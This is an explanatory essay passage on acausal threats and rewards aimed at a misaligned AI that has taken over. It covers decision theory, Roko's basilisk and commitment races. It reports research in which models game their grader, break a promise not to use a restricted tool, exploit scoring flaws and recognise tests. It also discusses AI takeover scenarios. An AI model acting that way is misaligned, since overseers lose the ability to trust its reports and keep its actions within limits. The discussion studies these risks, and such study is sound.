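Refusing threats works by making punishers give up, but a punisher could hope to make the AI give up in the same way. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that an agent that adopts logical decision theory (LDT) doesn't thereby cause the agents it bargains with to choose the policy it wants. They may not follow LDT, and even if they do, they may not all bargain in the same way. An agent that is confident the others will back down has a reason to make its own decision independent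 of theirs. Being updateless doesn't remove this reason, since an updateless punisher can ignore evidence that the AI refuses threats, just as the AI ignores evidence that it has been threatened.

Perfect mutual prediction would not obviously help. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code, and finds no obvious solution. The threatener might foresee that the target would refuse, and leave it alone. But the threatener might equally well commit to carrying out the threat, and the target, foreseeing that, might give in. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AIs, makes a similar point in response to Mikhail Samin's LessWrong post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. The commenter accepts that something, such as cooperation among targets, might give targets the advantage,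 but thinks other things might favour threateners. If each side tries to win by committing first, they end up in a race, which creates other problems.

One reason to refuse threats is that carrying them out usually leaves both sides worse off, so agents who don't know whether they will be threateners or targets have a common interest in making threats fail. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might even give up a profitable threat for this reason, if it thinks others decide in much the same way. But humans with a friendly superintelligence might be confident that nobody could threaten them, which would give them less reason to avoid making threats.

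DiGiovanni's reply shows that a policy of refusal cannot guarantee a small u, since punishers may have their own reasons for ignoring the policy. The AI therefore needs evidence about what punishers are like, which decision theory alone can't provide. The reply doesn't show that the AI should give in.

Other punishers might want to respond to the AI's policy but cannot observe it. Criminals who spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, often cannot tell in advance who will pay. They go by how often victims pay in general, so one victim's resolve does not deter them. In such cases, refusing helps an AI only if enough other AIs reason as it does, and so refuse when it refuses, to make threats no longer worthwhile. If it refuses alone while the others give in, it still receives the threats and suffers the penalties.

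*Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor of two parties has the advantage, because the better predictor can foresee the other's commitments and has to adapt to them. Nelson could not inspect the AI he hoped to deter when he made his promise in 2007. But he meant to let a friendly AI pick the best promise afterwards. If that AI found that no threat would have worked, he would presumably have carried none out, which made him a selective punisher.

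### Giving in some of the time

A punisher who can't tell in advance which targets will give in gains from threats on average only if enough of them do. Suppose Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and demands $1,000 not to. If she always carries out a refused threat and Bob pays with probability p, she expects to gain p × $1,000 − (1 − p) × $500, which is positive only if p is above 1/3. If fewer than a third of people like Bob pay, she does better not to threaten any of them.

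This also means Bob doesn't have to refuse every time. If Alice can see his policy, he can pay with a probability just below 1/3 and she still has no reason to threaten him. If she threatens him anyway, by mistake or out of spite, his expected loss is about $7,000, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses.

The limit on how often Bob can pay without making the threat profitable is Alice's cost when he refuses, divided by the sum of that cost and her gain when he pays. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* considers a version in which pressing the button costs Alice $5,000, so Bob could pay almost five times in six. The limit also rises if Bob can retaliate. If he has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, and is certain to press it if she presses hers, a refused threat costs her $2,500 in total and Bob can pay up to about 71% of the time. If harming Bob cost Alice almost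 nothing, he would have to refuse almost every time.

Samin turns partial refusal into a general rule, starting from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder considers $5 fair and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6. Samin would have the responder accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 a fair split would bring. For an offer of $1, the probability is slightly below 5/9. The proposer never gains by making an unfair offer, and the responder still gets something most of the time.

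People also turn down money to punish unfairness. According to *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, they usually reject offers below about 30% of the total, and most proposers offer an even split. An AI might also do better by turning down some low offers. In the running example, any reward above 4 planets leaves it better off than taking the Earth, so anyone who knew that it would accept any gain would offer just over 4 instead of 10. But an AI that turned down low offers would be negotiating for a larger reward, and it would still want to receive offers.

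Samin applies the same rule to threats using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If they crash, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 2. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, Samin would swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would give. The driver who usually swerves expects to lose about 4, whereas never swerving would mean losing 100 every time.

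Samin says the rule should apply even to a stone with "Threat" written on it. A commenter objected that if a boulder rolls towards your car, you obviously swerve. But if you swerve for boulders, others have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answered that you should swerve unless somebody sent the boulder to influence you. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* similarly thinks that even an updateless player should accept 5% from a bot that makes the same offer to everyone and that nobody controls. The rule also doesn't require people to ignore their mortgage, since a bank that repossesses a house is acting in its own interest and would do so even if borrowers never responded to warnings. The AI still has to work out where a punisher's stubbornness came from, which is Soares's worry about altered minds again. The commenter who brought up the boulder also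 asked whether anyone could derive Samin's results from a formal version of LDT, and another recalled Yudkowsky calling that an open problem.

Partial refusal is less useful to an AI facing distant punishers than it is to Bob, who sees Alice's threat before he decides. The AI has to decide without seeing any threat, so if it spares its creators a third of the time, it gives up a third of the Earth's value on average even if nobody has threatened it. If u is 0.2 and sparing them this rarely keeps the selective punishers away, the AI loses 0.8/3 in surrendered planets and another 0.8/3 in penalties. The total, 0.53, is more than the 0.4 it would lose by always refusing. The AI would also have to know how much the punishers gain if it spares the Earth and how much they lose by carrying out the penalty. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs never to give in.

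### When refusal is the best policy

Suppose again that the distant worlds have weight w, the penalty is R planets and sparing the creators means giving up c planets. Let u be the share who would still punish an AI whose policy was to refuse, including those who misjudge it. Let D be what the AI would lose to other agents if it were the kind that gives in. Refusing is the best policy when

w × R × u < (1 − w) × c + D.

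With the figures used here, this becomes 2u < 0.8 + D. If giving in would make the AI lose more than 1.2 planets to further demands, it should refuse even if every human punisher is completely sincere. If it expects to meet nobody else, D is 0 and the limit on u is 0.4 again. D could be negative if enough powerful agents deliberately punish refusers.

The inequality favours refusal when most punishers can read the AI's policy and care whether their threats work. A modest penalty and a lot to lose to other extortionists also favour refusal. A few sincere punishers with enormous penalties could reverse the result, unless D is also large. The case for accepting an offer doesn't depend on u, because a payer who only withholds the reward from an AI that refuses leaves it no worse off. Being known to accept offers also tends to attract more of them. To accept, the AI only needs to expect the reward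 to be worth more to it than the Earth it gives up.

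## Would a real AI reason this way?

The case for refusing threats assumes an AI that chooses its policy as a whole, and nobody knows whether the first AI to take over will do that. Soares expects a superintelligence to follow LDT. Matolcsi called his critics "weirdly overconfident" about this in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He sees a decent chance that the first AI will follow something like CDT, which he thinks is very common among humans.

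A commenter replied that people's responses to threats show they don't follow CDT. People do sometimes refuse demands even when refusing leaves them worse off. But Schwarz noted that pride can make a CDT agent do the same. A paperclip maximiser has no pride, so we can infer little from human behaviour about what it would do.

Soares and Matolcsi may also be describing AIs at different stages. Matolcsi would reward only an AI that rewrites itself never to harm humans before it becomes much smarter. An AI that first puts effort into testing whether it is in a simulation gets no planets. The scheme therefore depends on how the AI reasons soon after taking over. Even if Soares is right about mature superintelligences, the AI might have bound itself before becoming one.

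### What different AIs would do

The table below uses the figures from the example of one planet against ten. It assumes selective punishers, who threaten only an AI they expect to give in.

| Type of AI | Facing payers | Facing selective punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT, sure it is the original | Kills | Kills |
| Follows CDT, thinks it may be a copy | Spares, expects +1.2 | Spares, expects −0.8 |
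| Follows LDT | Spares, expects +1.2 | Kills, expects 0 |
| Dismisses simulations and distant worlds | Kills | Kills |

A CDT agent that thinks it may be a copy gives in to threats as readily as it accepts offers, because it takes the simulators' rule as fixed. Selective punishers can foresee this, so they would threaten the CDT agent and leave the LDT agent alone. Unscrupulous humans who wanted only to save the Earth might even prefer a CDT agent, because they could influence it without giving it any planets.

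Such an AI would also give in to anyone else who might be simulating it. Matolcsi accepts that it could be "mugged by outer gods in the long term". But he thinks humans would quite plausibly be the first simulators it thought of. If so, they would get their concession before anyone else made demands.

Matolcsi also wants to run many copies with a modest reward for each, rather than one copy with an enormous reward. Soares objected that the number of copies makes no difference, and he is right for an AI that maximises expected value. Suppose worlds where the AI is the original have nine times the weight of worlds where humans succeeded. If the humans run one copy and offer it 10 million planets, the odds that the AI is the copy are 1 to 9, and the odds multiplied by the reward come to about 1.1 million planets. If they run a million copies and offer each 10 planets, the odds are a million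 times higher and the reward is a million times lower, so the product is the same. Matolcsi agrees, but he isn't convinced that the AI will maximise expected value. An AI that reasons more like a person might pay attention to the offer if it were almost certainly in a simulation, but ignore a small chance of a huge reward.

An AI might also refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with this attitude wouldn't manage the complicated plotting needed to take over the world. But he admits that some politically shrewd people would never take a simulation argument seriously.

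### What current models answer

Researchers can at least ask today's language models what they would do. In 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a set of test questions now called DTBench. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's decision gives evidence about what similar agents do. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test understanding. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

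According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, the 2024 results showed that models with a better grasp of decision theory, and more capable models in general, were more likely to take one box. Those models are now long out of date, and understanding decision theory is no longer much of an obstacle. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 questions right.

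In informal tests with models from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* combined Newcomb's problem with the Smoking Lesion. In the Smoking Lesion, a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory (EDT), on a simple reading, advises against smoking because it would be a sign of having the gene. The models took one box and chose to smoke, as FDT recommends. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were asked outright which theory is correct, and each chose FDT all 100 times.

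These answers favour Soares's expectation over Matolcsi's, but only weakly. Models may have learned to endorse FDT from its promoters' writing, without using it to make decisions. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Its pilot results also suggest that models are less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves than to take one box, although the two problems have much the same structure and a model that followed LDT should do both.

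DTBench also isn't designed to test whether a model would refuse threats. It scores each attitude answer by whether it agrees with EDT, CDT, both or neither, with no separate score for LDT. An EDT agent can cooperate with its copy and still pay a blackmailer once the threat has arrived, because by then paying is correlated with the better outcome.

Some of the questions also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT, and is asked whether it must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. Cooper, who checked the benchmark's questions, points out that this answer obviously depends on more than the model's preferred decision theory.

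A willingness to cooperate also isn't enough to make a deal with a different kind of agent. Chan, who wrote *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025), makes this point in a comment on another experiment. Some recent models think about acausal reasoning when they play games, which seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies. But a model that merely expects other models to reason as it does may cooperate and be exploited, and Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. Similarly, an AI deciding whether to spare its creators would have to predict what payers and punishers would do, and agreeing with LDT doesn't give it that ability.

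Test conditions are another problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the models don't always express. A model that recognises Newcomb's problem as a test may give whatever answer it thinks its developers want. It also loses nothing by choosing one box in a questionnaire, whereas an AI that has taken over would have to give up a planet to spare humans.

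### What training might teach

Future AIs may also learn a decision theory as a side effect of training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested this on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 using reinforcement learning (RL). RL makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns high scores. The model played the prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. If both cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the other lost 1.

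For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 answers and scored each by its average result against the other 15. If eight cooperate, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. Training therefore makes the model more likely to defect, even though each answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. The method rewards each answer as if it had no connection with the others, which is how a CDT agent thinks about its copies.

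After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The model said that cooperating with a twin was irrational in 18 out of 20 trials, compared with none before. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never said yes, before or after training. Changing the wording hid most of what the model had learned, so a few questions about decision theory might easily fail to reveal a change in how an AI behaves.

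The experiment used a very simple setting so that the effect would be easy to observe. According to its write-up, companies are very unlikely to train their models directly on games like this, and later training might easily override the effect. Commenters disagreed about whether ordinary training moves models toward CDT. One argued that standard RL methods generally teach models to act as CDT recommends, and Manifund's *Acausal safety*, a funding proposal, makes a similar claim about most RL with several agents. Others replied that companies have strong commercial reasons to make copies of their models work together, and that giving every copy the same score removes the reward for sabotage. A commenter who helped develop DTBench said that more capable models tend to reject CDT, and took this as a sign that companies are not yet doing much of the training that would teach it.

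Even training for cooperation might not produce LDT. One commenter expects commercial pressure to favour "son-of-CDT", the forum name for the policy that a CDT agent would adopt if it could redesign itself for the future. Such an AI would keep its promises to people who can examine its policy, and refuse their blackmail, because that reputation benefits it. But it can't causally affect predictions made in other worlds, so it would ignore them unless it thought it might be a copy. It could therefore look like an LDT agent in its dealings on Earth and still respond to rewards and threats from other worlds as a CDT agent does.

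### Models that work for a grader

An AI might also respond to rewards from people it never meets because training has taught it to look for whatever is giving out rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies how far models do what they believe their grader, the process that scores their work, will reward. In one of its examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

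The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, wanted to change what a model believed about its grader without stating it in a prompt, since models can distrust claims made there. They took two copies of the same model and trained them further on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain style of code, style A, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If the first copy uses style A 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the "grader gap" is 50 points. A larger gap means the model follows the grader's preference more.

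Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without the tool. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more than the early version's did. To check the method, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

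This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the payers' scheme, because the models changed their behaviour in response to documents about a grader they never saw. Similarly, Matolcsi published his proposal partly so that a future AI would find it and take it as evidence of what simulators might reward. But the researchers trained their models on documents written to instil a single belief, whereas a few forum posts would be a tiny part of what an AI reads. The models had also learned during training that graders control their scores, and no AI has had that experience with people in other worlds.

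An AI that had taken over might conclude that nobody was grading it any more. Højmark and colleagues warn that good behaviour learned in order to please a grader may not last once the grader has no leverage. If the AI suspected that simulators were still scoring it, it might spare its creators, whether the simulators offered planets for sparing them or threatened a penalty for killing them. The experiments compared what different authorities wanted and did not compare rewards with penalties, so they give no reason to expect a reward-seeking AI to refuse threats.

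## What did the Roko's basilisk episode show?

In the best-known acausal threat, an AI threatens humans. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had foreseen it and done too little to help create it. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post within hours and banned the subject, and the ban made the idea famous. LessWrong users later named the idea after the basilisk in a 1988 story by the science fiction writer David Langford, an image that harms anyone who sees it. Langford took the name from a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

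Much of the original discussion survives only in copies and quotations. The article *Roko's basilisk* on LessWrong's wiki reproduces the central passage of the post and Yudkowsky's comments on it. RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, has an article with the same title that quotes more of the post and gives most of the dates.

### What Roko argued

On 22 July 2010 Roko published *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden*, which complained that charity has nothing like the market's way of paying people to do good. The next day's sequel contained a much nastier incentive. It concerned an AI that was supposed to be the good outcome. Yudkowsky had suggested building an AI to pursue what humanity would want on reflection, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He had also proposed timeless decision theory, an early version of LDT. Roko asked what an AI that combined the two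 might do:

1. Humans build a superintelligence that acts on humanity's considered wishes and weighs them as a utilitarian would, accepting harm to a few for a larger benefit to many.
2. People die every day that it doesn't exist, and a catastrophe could prevent it from ever existing. It would therefore prefer people in its past to have given more money to reducing such risks.
3. It can't send anything back in time, but people in its past can try to predict it. If they expect it to punish those who gave too little, some of them will give more.
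4. An AI that cares about the effects of being predicted may therefore commit itself to punishing them.
5. The threat can influence only people who foresee it, so the AI punishes those who knew about the risks and gave less than all their disposable income. It leaves everyone else alone.

The victims would mostly be people who were already donating. Roko imagined a world of "fun and plenty" for those who had ignored the problem and a living hell for perhaps the less generous half of those who had worked on it. He thought this would be unjust, but exactly what a utilitarian would do.

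His own way out was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to donating any winnings. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, the buyer wins in some branch, so the commitment would count as doing his share. When someone asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". According to RationalWiki's article, the post also discussed acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches, which sounds close to the payers' scheme.

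Others had already considered the idea. Stuart Armstrong had written about "acausal blackmail" on LessWrong that March. Roko was an intern at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He reported that somebody there had worried about such punishments so much that they had terrible nightmares.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied by calling Roko an idiot. He wrote, largely in capitals, that thinking in enough detail about a superintelligence that might blackmail you is the only thing that could give it a motive to carry out the threat. Although nobody had formally proved the right policy, he thought it was obviously to "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail", and that humans should leave any trade worth making to a friendly AI. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares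 and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them in this way knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure that he knew it himself.

Roko deleted everything he had written on the site and left. He came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he had never come across any of these ideas. The ban lasted until October 2015.

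In 2014 Yudkowsky explained his reaction on Reddit. He wrote that he had yelled "very foolishly" because he was shocked that somebody who thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had promptly published it. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV, but he had worried that some variant might work. Since nobody stood to gain from reading about it, he saw no reason to leave the post up.

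A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a post that accompanied the end of the ban, disagreed, arguing that the 2010 outburst showed Yudkowsky thought the argument could be repaired and was genuinely scared of it. The commenter has a point, since Yudkowsky did warn in his 2010 comment that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do "extremely evil things". But he also told readers in that comment to ignore such threats. He seems to have thought this kind of idea might be dangerous without believing that Roko's argument was sound.

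Most commenters rejected the argument at once, though RationalWiki reports that some complained that reading the post had put them in more danger. Journalists and critics often took the ban as proof that LessWrong's users believed the argument. A 2014 article in *Slate* described them as "freaked out" without establishing how many believed it. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers and former readers, 142 of 1,606 respondents (8.8%) said the basilisk had made them anxious. Another 189 (11.8%) said it had, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, and people can be anxious about an argument without believing it, so the survey is weak evidence of how many accepted it. The mistake persists in a 2026 blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, which presents the basilisk as a "belief" that comes from Yudkowsky's website.

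The basilisk is also often wrongly described as a way of raising money for AI research. Roko wanted people to avoid building an AI that would reason like this. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side.

### Why most people who examine it reject it

A little algebra helps to explain three of the objections. Suppose the AI gains G when a person gives everything, and loses C when it punishes someone who doesn't. Let p be the probability that the person gives if the AI's real policy is to punish, and q the probability if its real policy is to do nothing. Compared with doing nothing, a policy of punishing changes the AI's expected result by

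(p − q) × G − (1 − p) × C.

The most common objection is that once the AI exists, the donations are in the past, so punishing anyone only uses up resources. That is correct for an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT). But an AI that follows logical decision theory (LDT) would still count the benefit of the donations, because it treats its policy and people's predictions of that policy as linked. Yudkowsky acknowledged this. The reasons some theorists give for cooperating with a copy of oneself in the prisoner's dilemma are also reasons to doubt that the AI would drop the threat.

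Yudkowsky's own main objection is that people can't predict the AI well enough. The AI would do best if people believed in the punishment and it never had to carry it out. A frightened reader who vaguely imagines a vengeful machine will be just as frightened whether or not the real machine would punish anyone. If such a reader has a 30% chance of giving everything, p and q are both 0.3, and the AI gains nothing from a policy of punishing and loses 0.7C. The threat is worth carrying out only if the reader's behaviour depends on what the AI will really do. He thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get into that position even on purpose. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, written by a LessWrong moderator, suggests that it might take a brain the size of a planet.

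This objection is about how little humans know, so it doesn't depend on which decision theory is right. It applies to an LDT agent as well as a CDT agent.

People can also refuse. If someone would never give in, p and q are both 0, so the AI would lose C by punishing them and gain nothing. This is the same argument as the one for refusing threats, and it likewise fails against an AI that punishes regardless. Also, a donor who follows CDT and is sure that the AI punishes people who don't give should give, because the AI comes later and the donor can causally affect how it treats them. To refuse, the donor would need to choose a policy, as an LDT agent does, or be stubborn.

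The last common objection is that many other AIs are possible, and some of them might punish the people who obeyed Roko's. It resembles an objection made by critics of Pascal's wager, who say that a person who worships one god out of prudence may offend another. Yudkowsky raised this objection in the original discussion, and Roko accepted the comparison with Pascal's wager in 2020. An academic article, *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, goes further and treats thought experiments of this kind as implicit religion. The objection doesn't depend on a particular decision theory, but the opposing threats cancel out only if they are about equally likely and equally severe. They may not be equally likely, because Roko was writing for people who hoped to build something like the AI he described.

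Those people could also choose a different design. Yudkowsky said that if he expected an AI to torture people for not helping it, he would "just build a different AI instead". He thought it was obvious that an AI that really followed human values would never do this.

LessWrong's readers gave Roko's post a score of −8, but the argument still has defenders. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026) argues for a version of it, though it concedes that Roko's original AI is unlikely to exist.

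### The same objections when an AI is the target

Punishers who want to save people like themselves from a misaligned AI are in roughly the position of Roko's superintelligence, and the AI is in the position of the donors.

| | Roko's basilisk | Punishing AIs that kill their creators |
|---|---|---|
| Who threatens | A future AI that acts on human values | Humans in another world, helped by a friendly superintelligence |
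| Who is the target | People who foresaw that AI | A misaligned AI that has taken over |
| What the threatener demands | All disposable income | The Earth, a tiny part of what the AI could own |
| How well the target can predict the threatener | Hardly at all | Perhaps very well, once the AI has had time to grow |
| How well the threatener can predict the target | Records may show who gave, but it would have to reconstruct people who have died | Perhaps very well, if it can work out what AIs other worlds would build |
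| What carrying out the threat costs | Computing power, and a gross violation of the AI's own values | Resources, and little cruelty if the penalty is fewer paperclips |
| Whether the target can prevent the threatener from existing | Yes, by building something else | No |

Some of the basilisk's weaknesses disappear when the threat is aimed at a misaligned AI. The basilisk requires an AI devoted to human welfare to torture humans, which is nearly a contradiction, whereas destroying paperclips hurts nobody the punishers care about. The misaligned AI also can't get rid of its punishers by building something different, because they are in another world. And it would lose almost nothing by sparing the Earth, while a donor who obeyed the basilisk would lose all their spare money.

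The objection that punishing gains nothing applies equally here. By the time the humans in the other world can punish anyone, they are safe, and destroying paperclips would not benefit them. If they follow CDT, they will leave the paperclips alone unless they have bound themselves to carry out the threat or care about keeping their word. Nelson had a similar worry about his own plan.

A superintelligence could also refuse to respond to threats, and could probably do so better than a person. Someone who decides to ignore the basilisk may still worry about it, but an AI might be able to rewrite itself so that it reliably ignored threats, and the punishers' superintelligence might be able to verify that it had. However, nobody has proved that an AI would choose to do this. The LessWrong wiki's article says that no one has yet formally solved how to define an equilibrium free of blackmail, and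 Yudkowsky's "obvious" policy was a guess about what a finished theory would recommend.

The objection about prediction weakens the most. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but is "pretty worried" about what happens once AI exists, aligned or not, because the argument from human limits will no longer apply. Yudkowsky himself allowed that two AIs with strong enough knowledge of each other might be able to cooperate with confidence if they were sufficiently motivated.

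They might not even need simulations. The same post quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that civilisations could reach agreements far more easily by writing short proofs about each other. If A simulates B while B simulates A, each simulation has to contain another, without end, but a proof can refer to itself and still finish in a few lines. Critch uses this to argue that distant civilisations would mostly settle on widely shared norms, and that one-on-one deals, including deals with something like a basilisk, would matter less. But a method that makes agreements easier to reach would presumably also make threats easier to understand.

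In the algebra above, a capable AI could push p − q close to 1 by sparing its creators if it worked out that the punishers would punish it, and killing its creators if it worked out that the punishers were bluffing. But even an AI that understood the punishers perfectly could have a policy of killing its creators whatever the punishers do, which would make p and q both 0. A superintelligence has to choose such a policy to be protected from threats, while humans are protected automatically because they can't see what a superintelligence would do.

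An AI might also have to decide before it can predict anyone that well, since Matolcsi would reward an AI only if it chose soon after taking over. A CDT agent that thinks it may be a copy could still spare its creators based on a rough guess about its simulators. But that guess would be the same whether or not the simulators carried out their threats, so they would have the same reason to bluff as Roko's AI.

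The objection that other AIs might punish the opposite conduct is somewhat weaker when the target of the threat is a misaligned AI. A person in 2010 had hardly any evidence about what future superintelligences would want, but a misaligned AI can study its creators and everything they have written. It can reasonably conclude that humans elsewhere are much more likely to penalise killing humans than sparing them. It may still have to consider non-human punishers that want something else entirely.

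People who dismiss Roko's basilisk because a human can't model a superintelligence don't yet have a reason to dismiss the scheme to threaten an AI from other possible worlds. They probably do have one if they dismiss the basilisk because there is no point in threatening a target that refuses to give in. This assumes that the AI chooses its policy as a whole and that few of its punishers would punish it whether or not the threat could influence it.

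### Attention, censorship and the missing offers

Roko's AI punishes only people who foresaw it, so anyone who has never thought about it is safe. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* therefore advises readers to stop thinking about acausal threats if doing so is dangerous, and argues that if it isn't, worrying about them is mostly a waste of time. When the moderator wrote this, a new user worried about such threats posted about them on LessWrong about once a month. The moderator found that no explanation really satisfied these people, because they could always think of another version that it hadn't covered. *Is acausal extortion possible?* contains a similar exchange. One person says that anyone who gives in to such a threat merely shows the power of human imagination, since we don't even know that other worlds exist. The worried reader replies that they are fairly convinced other worlds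 exist, and asks for an argument that would work even if they do.

A misaligned AI could in principle protect itself in the same way, by never working out what punishers in other worlds would do, but then it would never find out about those offering rewards either. Yudkowsky could tell humans to leave acausal trade to a friendly AI, but a misaligned AI has nobody to leave it to. Refusing threats as a policy would protect it from selective punishers just as well, without making it miss any offers.

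The ban is now a stock example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. RationalWiki, the main source on the affair for several years, says it wrote its article partly because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing its editors for help. The deleted discussions were mostly arguments against the basilisk, so the ban kept those arguments from the people who needed them. Interest kept growing, and in 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Today's xkcd* complained that Yudkowsky's reaction had spread the idea to many more people and damaged the site's reputation, and that he could have foreseen this.

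Censorship sometimes works, and another LessWrong user pointed out that nobody hears about those cases. A large technology forum on Reddit automatically removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky deleted the post conspicuously, with a furious comment in capitals, after many people had already read it. The episode is stronger evidence against suppressing an idea that way than against keeping quiet about one.

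People retell the torture, but hardly anyone remembers that the episode also involved offers. Yudkowsky recommended accepting good trades in the same sentence as ignoring blackmail, and Roko seems to have discussed trading with unfriendly AIs in his post. Later accounts of Nelson's proposal also dropped the reward and kept the penalty. Two cases don't prove much, and frightening stories spread for many reasons, but nothing in Roko's reasoning favours punishment over reward. An AI that wanted people to help create it could instead promise to reward those who did and do nothing to the rest, and a reader of the wiki article asked about this possibility.

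A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* described how such AIs might compete for human help. An AI that both punished and rewarded would attract more support than one that only punished. A third could undercut them both by offering the same terms for a one-off fee of $1,000, or even one cent. Finally, "Roko's Benefactor" would drop the punishments, and most people would prefer to support it because they don't want to see others suffer. Another commenter replied that none of these AIs would have to keep its promises once it existed, and that the winner might well be "Roko's Deceiver".

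## What happens when several punishers race to commit themselves?

An AI that predictably ignores threats deters selective punishers, while a punisher who predictably punishes regardless gives the AI a reason to yield. Either commitment works only if the other side learns of it before settling its own policy, so each side wants to commit first. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns the others' commitments. The best-known account is Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), though he notes that people had been thinking about the problem since 2009.

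### Chicken

The game of chicken shows why someone would want to commit first. The table uses the same payoffs as before, with 0 for each driver if both swerve. The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +5 |
| Alice goes straight | +5, −1 | −100, −100 |

If Alice expects Bob to go straight, she should swerve, because losing 1 is better than losing 100. So Bob can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, provided Alice sees him do it and still has hers. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

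Now suppose Alice has to decide whether to throw out her wheel without seeing whether Bob has thrown out his. If neither does, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each expects to gain 2. Let q be the chance that Bob has thrown out his wheel. Alice expects 5(1 − q) − 100q if she throws hers out and 2(1 − q) − q if she keeps it, so throwing it out is better only if q is below about 3%. Two drivers who understand the payoffs but each wrongly put the chance at 1% will both throw out their wheels and crash.

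Kokotajlo expects this trouble among "consequentialists", meaning agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might yield and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they yield to credible threats. Reputation usually keeps this in check, since a consequentialist won't yield if that would attract more bullies. But it will yield when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little enough.

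An AI and a punisher in different worlds share no clock, so which of them counts as committing first depends on how much each has worked out about the other when it binds itself. A punisher can be first even if it lives a million years after the AI, as long as the AI works out what the punisher will do before fixing its own policy. Thinking about the other side is therefore risky, because an agent may discover a commitment and then yield to it. Kokotajlo points out that consequentialists would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing earlier, when it knows less.

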